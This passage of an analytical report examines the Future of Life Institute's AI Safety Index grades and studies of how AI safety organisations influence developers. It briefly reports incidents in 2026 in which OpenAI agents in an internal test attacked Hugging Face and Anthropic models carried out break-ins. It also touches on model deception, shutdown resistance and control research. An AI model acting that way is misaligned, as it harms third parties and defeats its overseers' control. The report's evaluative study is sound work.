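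In that edition the top three companies kept their order, and no company got an A in any domain. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that failed were each from a different continent. Reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Russell complained that companies were backing away from their commitment to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

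### Better policies, but no plan for superintelligence

Developers improved most in safety frameworks and hardly at all in existential safety. The grades here run in order from December 2024 to July 2026:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+, C, C+, B- | D+, D, D, D+ |
| OpenAI | D-, C, C+, C+ | D-, F, D, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D-, D+, C+, C | D, D-, D, D |
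| Meta | F, D+, D+, C- | F, F, F, F |
| xAI | F, D+, D+, D | F, F, F, F |

Much of the improvement in frameworks was real. When FLI published its first edition, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a framework. Meta and xAI followed, and Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people or pursue the wrong goals.

Anthropic's latest grade is harder to explain because it rose to a B-, the highest any company has had in this domain, even though the company had dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that dropping the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind had also weakened its pledge, and its grade fell. Reviewers liked the detail in Anthropic's framework, including its definitions, risk tiers and named officer in charge. They seem to have given this more weight than the loss of the promise, though the change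 of panellists may also have helped.

The existential safety domain covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, how it monitors the models it uses internally, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. In December 2025 no company scored above a D. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached a D+, the same grade Anthropic received in the first edition.

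The panel's main complaint has barely changed. In July 2025 one reviewer wrote that no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for what to do if it built AGI. A year later reviewers still found no explicit strategy, even at the top three, which scored above an F mainly because of their research and their help for outsiders. Reviewers also doubted the methods these companies rely on, such as studying a model's internal workings. This might reveal that the model is deceiving people, but one reviewer objected that detecting deception doesn't prevent it.

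Some reviewers want companies to show, preferably with numbers, that the risk is acceptably low. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network, so a D partly reflects the state of the science, and a company can't raise its grade much through effort alone. In December 2025 FLI advised companies either to present a credible plan for controlling such systems or to make clear that they wouldn't build them. At present a company could probably only do the second, which is close to what FLI campaigns for.

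### Whether companies respond to their grades

The index has changed who answers FLI's questions. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) engaged with the survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to published material, and OpenAI declined to take part. FLI lowered the transparency score of companies that didn't engage by one grade step. OpenAI answered the second survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the third, and Meta the fourth, in 2026. Z.ai has answered all four. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have never replied, and xAI stopped in 2026.

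There would have been no survey without the index, so the index's effect here is unusually easy to identify. But a company can answer questions without changing what it does. In 2024 FLI asked whether xAI had an internal body that reviewed its release decisions. xAI answered "Not E's style", presumably a reference to Elon Musk. On internal audits, somebody at xAI wrote, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening." xAI had no safety team at the time but had begun interviewing for one. In 2026 the panel still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

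A better test is whether companies followed FLI's advice. In July 2025 FLI listed changes that it thought would raise each company's score with fairly little effort:

| Advice in July 2025 | Companies | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had done so |
| Publish a safety framework | Zhipu AI, DeepSeek | Neither had done so |
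| Improve a draft safety framework | xAI | xAI had completed it, but got a D |
| Publish a first plan for controlling AGI | All seven | The panel found no credible plan |

The most likely example of the index influencing a developer is Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report dangers and what protects them if they do. Written records show that FLI asked for the policy in July 2025, that by December Anthropic had shared details with FLI and promised to publish it, and that Anthropic had published it by July 2026.

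Anthropic's decision to publish also has other plausible explanations. OpenAI had already published its own policy, after press reports about agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, so Anthropic was behind its closest competitor. California had also passed a law in September 2025, SB 53, that protects AI workers who report serious dangers. FLI doesn't report that Anthropic credited the index. The index may well have brought publication forward, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice and hadn't followed it a year later, though Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details.

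The frameworks from Meta and xAI are weaker evidence. Both companies had promised to publish one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven months before FLI first graded developers. xAI also mentioned its "upcoming" framework in the first survey, so it was already planning one before it received an F.

Companies have also dropped practices that earned them praise. In July 2025 reviewers commended Anthropic for not training on users' conversations by default, and for being the only company that had run a trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model made bioterrorism easier. Anthropic changed its default on user data the next month. Its next assessment included no trial with human participants, and in July 2026 FLI found that no company had run one on the flagship model it graded.

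Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, came last in July 2026. The company then told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

Mistral has a point, because reviewers have marked companies down for releasing open models, whose safeguards people can remove. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models and scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral could have published a safety framework and answered the survey without closing its models.

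### Objections to the index

FLI is also trying to stop the companies it grades. Since December 2025, one of the index's ten indicators for information sharing has been whether a company endorses FLI's own statement against superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with FLI. It can also lose marks for not answering FLI's survey, which is another of the ten indicators.

FLI replies that independent experts assign the grades, and that it chooses them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But the panel isn't neutral about AI risk. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and signed FLI's request for a pause. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction and has been affiliated with both CHAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. These people may grade fairly, but they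 come largely from the same circle as the six organisations, so their agreement with FLI is weak evidence that FLI is right.

The indicator about FLI's statement probably distorts the scores little by itself. If a panellist weighted all ten indicators equally, it would be worth at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points of the overall score. No leading developer's chief executive signed the statement, so the indicator is very unlikely to have affected the top of the ranking.

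A more serious objection is that the index rewards what companies publish over what they do. FLI largely concedes this. It can't verify companies' claims, so it assumes they are true, and it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. It tries to compensate by including results from independent safety tests. In 2026 it also added indicators for serious incidents and for military work.

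Anthropic's grade for current harms shows how hard this is to fix. It rose from C+ to B-, the highest in the domain, in the edition that introduced those indicators. In the same edition, the panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 girls. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) presents this as the index's central contradiction. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, so the panel had to rely on reports of the link. Anthropic had given up a Pentagon contract rather than accept unrestricted use of its model, and at least one reviewer gave it credit for its limits on domestic surveillance.

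The grades also depend on personal judgement. FLI defends this as a way to use the panellists' expertise, but admits that it makes the results less consistent. In December 2025 three grades were enough to produce a domain score. If one of three panellists had given a C instead of a B, the domain score would have fallen by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06, nearly twice the gap between the highest and lowest of Anthropic's last three overall scores. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the panellists disagree. It could easily release the grades without names.

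### The grades and the incidents of summer 2026

FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best overall scores. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades, though no comparable break-in by their models is publicly known.

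OpenAI and Anthropic had more opportunities for this kind of accident because they had some of the most capable models and tested them on hacking. They also told the public about it, while a company that got an F for information sharing might have had a similar incident and kept quiet. The accidents therefore don't show that the grades should be reversed. Anthropic's break-ins dated back to April, well before FLI's cut-off, but the panel couldn't consider them because Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed them.

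The panel's written comments were more useful than its letter grades. Reviewers warned that companies were neglecting the risks of models they used internally before release. OpenAI had told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff, and FLI advised it to assess those risks first. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test, so the panel had identified roughly the right weakness. Readers could not have identified it from OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, which tied with Anthropic's for the highest grade in that domain.

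One earlier grade was a better predictor of later harm. In December 2025, xAI was the only company to get an F for current harms, partly because of very poor results on a safety test. By the next edition, reviewers were citing reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. One success is weak evidence that the grades predict harm, especially as xAI's poor record was already well known.

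To test the grades fairly, someone would have to run every company's models under the same conditions and count how often they broke out. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to let evaluators inside. Those evaluators could supply some of this evidence for the two companies, but not for the ones with the worst grades.

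## How the organisations' influence has been evaluated

Nobody grades the organisations on how much they change what developers do, though the AI Safety Index grades the developers themselves. Researchers have mostly studied what is easier to observe, such as co-authorship, funding and what developers publish. Critics have argued that the organisations' influence is real and mostly harmful. None of this work follows a developer's decision from the first proposal to the final approval, so none of it measures counterfactual influence directly, although some of it helps to rule out some possibilities.

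### An insider's verdict

Sandberg's closing history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is also a self-assessment. He thinks FHI did best when it took up neglected topics early and stayed with them for years, and he concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large grant. He also credits FHI's mix of disciplines and the administrators who joined in the research. FHI usually hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to only about 30% of them, which let it take chances on unusual candidates.

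The failures he lists concern running an institute and dealing with the rest of Oxford. He lists no mistaken idea about AI and no failed attempt to persuade a developer.

FHI stated on its first website that it aimed to become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects. On whether it succeeded, Sandberg writes, "We leave that to the future to evaluate properly." He adds that FHI did unexpectedly well for something planned to last three years, but could have achieved far more. He is most confident about the organisations and fields it helped to start, though he notes that many of them have different goals.

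Sandberg's history of FHI can't show whether developers would have acted differently without it. He knows what FHI's researchers wrote and whom they met, but not what happened in a developer's meetings afterwards. As he points out, people once sneered at many of FHI's topics and later took them seriously, but AI also improved enormously in those years, which would have made AI risk a respectable topic anyway. A fairer test would compare the topics FHI promoted with similar ones it ignored. Sandberg writes that effective altruism taught FHI to choose research by its likely counterfactual impact, but he doesn't estimate how large that impact turned out to be.

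Belfield's 2020 paper on activism has a similar limitation. He lists open letters, new research centres, more than a dozen sets of AI principles that followed the Asilomar conference, and contributions to over 30 national and international AI strategies. This is a record of activity, and the fact that the principles came after Asilomar doesn't show that the conference led to them. The funder reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012 and 2016 were tougher, but they mainly judged the quality of its work, not its effect on developers.

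### How a community supplies developers with staff

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study in the journal *First Monday* that treats AI safety much as an anthropologist might treat a profession. They describe it as an epistemic community, the same idea that Belfield applied to AI workers, and examined four places where it forms its members and ideas:

- web forums and career advice;
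- forecasts of AI progress;
- research papers;
- prize competitions.

The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and keeps reading safety papers that other members post. The employer now has an employee who shares the community's view of which dangers matter, even though no organisation has lobbied the company.

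This account of how the staff channel works is convincing, and it helps to explain why six small organisations could have more influence than their budgets suggest. The supply of recruits has also grown. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed's co-authors worked, Ahmed's group also studied the working habits of people in alignment research.

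But Ahmed and her colleagues studied only one community, so they had nothing to compare it with. The student they describe might have taken the same job without joining any group, and might have no say in what the company releases. To show influence, researchers would have to find out how many of a developer's safety staff came by these routes and whether their teams made different decisions from other teams.

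Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes a study's conclusion that members of the AI safety community, spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, will continue to influence the debate. He is less sure that they change anything. In his view, the 2023 letter calling for a pause attracted press coverage but "did nothing to slow AI's momentum".

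### A map of co-authors

Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of co-authorship links stay within AI safety or within AI ethics, but their method complicates the apparent split into two closed camps. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers, counting those who matched only safety keywords as pure safety and those who matched both safety and ethics keywords as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of links stay within the safety or ethics camp seems to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that the figure for ethics is 68.2%. If there are 100 links between the two camps, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay inside a camp. That matches the published total without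 counting any links to mixed authors. One stray keyword can make someone mixed, so the 51% doesn't prove that half of these researchers work seriously on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the safety and ethics camps depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, and 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so nearly all of the effect comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

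None of this shows how an idea reaches a developer, because people can read one another's work, talk to one another or hire one another without writing a paper together. The data also begin in 2020, after the publication of *Superintelligence*, the founding of OpenAI and its decision to hold back GPT-2, so they miss the years when the six organisations had the fewest rivals for developers' attention.

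### Papers that ignore the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the two fields write about each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, some of them from the websites of 35 research groups and individuals. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field, and again on how far it combines the two. From the scores they sorted 3,536 papers into four groups:

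| Attitude to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 |
| Coexistence, with separate agendas | 72 |
| Bridging, with shared problems and open disagreement | 59 |
| Confrontation, with attempts to discredit the other side | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a refusal to deal with the other side, but a paper can get the lowest score for engagement by never mentioning the other side. An engineer who measures errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. Ordinary specialisation probably explains most of the 95.4% in the first row.

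They also found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This gives many claims of influence a rival explanation. Ethics researchers at Google, for example, proposed the model card, so a developer that becomes more open about its models may be responding to ethics researchers as well as, or instead of, the six organisations. Kasirzadeh works partly for Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how people describe this influence, though nothing in the counts favours the company.

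### Dates and grants

A 2026 data-based genealogy of AI safety research covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, along with 129 people and organisations and 18 lines of research. Its main finding is that the field moved from philosophy to experiments. Work on foundations and strategy, including much of the early work of FHI and MIRI, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

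The direction of change is plausible, but the percentages are unreliable because the 67% comes from just nine events and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than early ones. The genealogy also gives 2005 as the year MIRI was founded, which is five years too late.

Its grant records show why money can be a misleading measure of influence. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but most of the increase was the $30 million grant to OpenAI, so it isn't good evidence of a boom in research. The genealogy also shows that money and research attention often arrive years apart, so a grant and a burst of papers on the same subject may be largely unrelated.

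Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of an idea spreading. The number of preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. These counts can't show whether developers adopted the method for safety or to improve their products.

### What developers choose to study

In 2025, Ilan Strauss and colleagues searched 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six American universities, and found that 1,178, about one in eight, were about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on work before release, mainly alignment and testing, and focused less on problems that appear once people use a system, such as bias.

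A company with no fear of extinction might well choose to work on alignment and testing, although the organisations had asked for both for years and could claim this work as a success. Alignment training makes a chatbot follow instructions, and testing before launch saves the company from embarrassment. The company can do both with its own computers and data. Research on harm after release is riskier for the company, because it may produce evidence for a regulator or a lawsuit.

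A much larger count, of papers from anywhere and not just from developers, gives some support to convenience. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics in the final year. These are some of the main topics among the 2,182 safety papers:

| Main topic | Papers |
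|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 |
| Red-teaming | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Agent foundations | 37 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 2 |
| Biological risks | 1 |

The last four rows, which are closest to the catastrophes the organisations warn about, total 28 papers, or 1.3%. Agent foundations, which MIRI worked on for years, has 37. If the organisations had set the agenda, these numbers should be higher. The timing also suggests another cause, since the number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave thousands of researchers a new kind of system to study.

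But conferences are a poor place to look for this work, because METR and the developers mostly publish tests for dangerous capabilities in their own reports, and many alignment researchers post on websites. Silva also gave each paper only one main topic, so a paper on interpretability that aims to catch a deceptive model wouldn't count as research on deception. The true share of work on catastrophe is certainly higher than 1.3%, though nobody knows by how much.

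Developers also publish only some of their research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked drafts for anything unflattering, so researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Outsiders therefore can't tell from published papers how much alarming research a developer is doing.

Convenience is probably enough to explain the popular topics. Influence better explains work that no customer has asked for, such as testing whether a model resists being shut down, especially if that work began before models were capable of resisting. Strauss and his colleagues' totals combine both kinds of work, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

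### Whether the warnings serve the industry

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns about automated decisions, has argued that talk of existential risk is a strategy that serves the AI industry. This resembles the charge of hype and distraction that Bender and her colleagues made against the pause letter, but it doesn't require anybody to be lying, because a company can use the credibility that even sincere organisations provide.

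Transformer describes a version of this called safety-washing. Unlike tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, AI companies announce the danger and then say they must build the technology quickly before somebody worse does.

Developers' safety frameworks are the best evidence for the argument. Silva points out that they concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a company could find that its model treats black users worse in decisions about jobs or housing, and its framework would not require it to act. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. If the organisations did shape the frameworks, the critics have found a drawback of that influence, because most frameworks list nearly the same dangers as the organisations do. But there is another possible explanation for this focus, which is that governments worry about weapons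 and hacking without a think tank's prompting, and many countries already have laws against discrimination.

The argument is weaker against the organisations' demands, because fear of extinction is useful to a company mainly while nobody makes it act on that fear. The heads of the leading developers didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) requests for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, and if OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were advertising, they were an expensive form of it.

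AlgorithmWatch is also making a claim about influence, so it faces the same test as the organisations. It would have to show that legislators would have done more about present harms if nobody had talked to them about extinction. Evidence for that is as hard to produce as evidence for FLI's claim to have changed the European law.

### The argument from ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a deeper criticism in a 2024 paper, also in *First Monday*. Silva summarises their case, which concerns seven overlapping movements that they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The argument has roughly three steps:

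1. The movements inherited ideas about intelligence and human worth from the eugenics of the early twentieth century.
2. They expect superintelligence to bring either a utopia or the end of humanity.
3. People who believe this have a strong reason to build it themselves, before someone else does.

The third step is the most persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the first. OpenAI's founders reasoned in roughly this way, and the same reasoning underlies the charge that the organisations' warnings accelerated AI. Some evidence supports the first step, including Bostrom's 1996 email, but the origins of a claim about AI are weak evidence of whether it is true. Committed eugenicists contributed a great deal to modern statistics, and nobody rejects significance tests for that reason.

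The worry about machines is also older and broader than the bundle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The bundle also covers both MIRI and the developers MIRI wants to stop, so it doesn't explain why a particular company took one position or the other.

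Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against going from criticising a field's assumptions to attributing bad intentions to its founders, as people often do in these disputes. They also object to the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. Many engineers who work on alignment have probably never thought much about the far future.

Silva's study takes up the ideological critique and adds quantitative evidence. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names black communities. About 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, as Silva acknowledges, because the classification normally puts research on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore added a check that doesn't depend on those labels and found that only three of 254 papers about race describe racial harm as a safety issue.

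Some of those 254 papers are about safety measures. Researchers found, for example, that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. If safety researchers treat that as someone else's subject, they miss a fault in their own tools. This is a real failing, but the counts can't show that eugenics caused it. People who mostly study the inside of neural networks would seldom mention any group of people, whatever the history of their field. Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk" had earlier made a related complaint about whose values the field represents.

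### The cost of a closed circle

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers avoided the delays of universities by building their own system for training, funding and publishing, but lost some useful checks by doing so. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. In the San Francisco area, researchers, funders and developers' staff often share offices, friends and sometimes homes. In 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger listed the reasons people gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

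Such a group risks finding what it expects to find. Transformer cites researchers who compare recent work on scheming by AI systems to ape-language studies from about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' behaviour. These researchers want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, used a pilot study of ten alignment papers to try to measure the lack of outside checks. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A paper that announces a new result can hardly cite somebody else's replication of it, so this finding is less serious than it sounds. Navaie also coded the papers alone and didn't compare them with ordinary AI research. Nine of the ten papers properly discussed their limitations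 or remaining risks.

Defenders answer that speed matters. Even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper, and by then developers may have replaced the model it describes. Frazier adds that the community is hard to dismiss as a clique, he thinks, because it includes lawyers, philosophers and biologists from many countries, as well as people who build AI and could lose a lot from strict regulation. This is a fair reply to the charge of narrow self-interest, but people from different professions and countries can still read the same forum and depend on the same donor.

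METR's founder and several of its researchers came from developers, which must have made developers more willing to listen to them. The same ties make it harder for outsiders to trust METR's judgment of a staff member's former employer, even though Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith. The events of summer 2026 reduced this problem a little, because Hugging Face could see for itself that somebody had attacked it.

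Transformer also has ties to the field, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving. This makes its criticism of the field more believable.

### Whether existential risk crowds out other concerns

The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi remain the most direct test of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people, and they found no such effect on ordinary readers. This is the only study discussed here that can show cause and effect, because it assigned participants at random. But the participants read only a few headlines, far less than people see over years of news coverage.

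Silva's counts provide a rough test of whether safety has displaced ethics among researchers. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed at about 5–7%. At the main machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. Safety research doesn't appear to have shrunk ethics research, but it might have limited its growth.

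Crowding out looks most likely in the safety frameworks, where a company has to decide which dangers can stop a release. Comparing early drafts with the published versions might show whether anyone proposed a threshold for discrimination and, if so, who removed it, but developers haven't released those drafts.

### The methods compared

| Method and example | What it shows best | What it misses |
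|---|---|---|
| Insider's history (Sandberg) | Intentions, contacts, dates | Developers' own reasons; any comparison case |
| Study of a community (Ahmed and colleagues) | How people and ideas reach developers | Whether those people change decisions |
| Co-authorship network (Roytburg and Miller) | Who works with whom | Reading, hiring, private advice; everything before 2020 |
| Reading of two literatures (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | Shared and separate concerns | The difference between silence and refusal |
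| Record of events and grants (the 2026 genealogy) | The order of events | Causes; much of the early history |
| Count of conference papers (Silva) | Which topics grew | Reports and posts outside conferences |
| Count of company and university papers (Strauss and colleagues) | What developers are willing to publish | Unpublished work; motives |
| Survey experiment (Hoes and Gilardi) | The effect of a message on the public | The effect on developers, funders and legislators |
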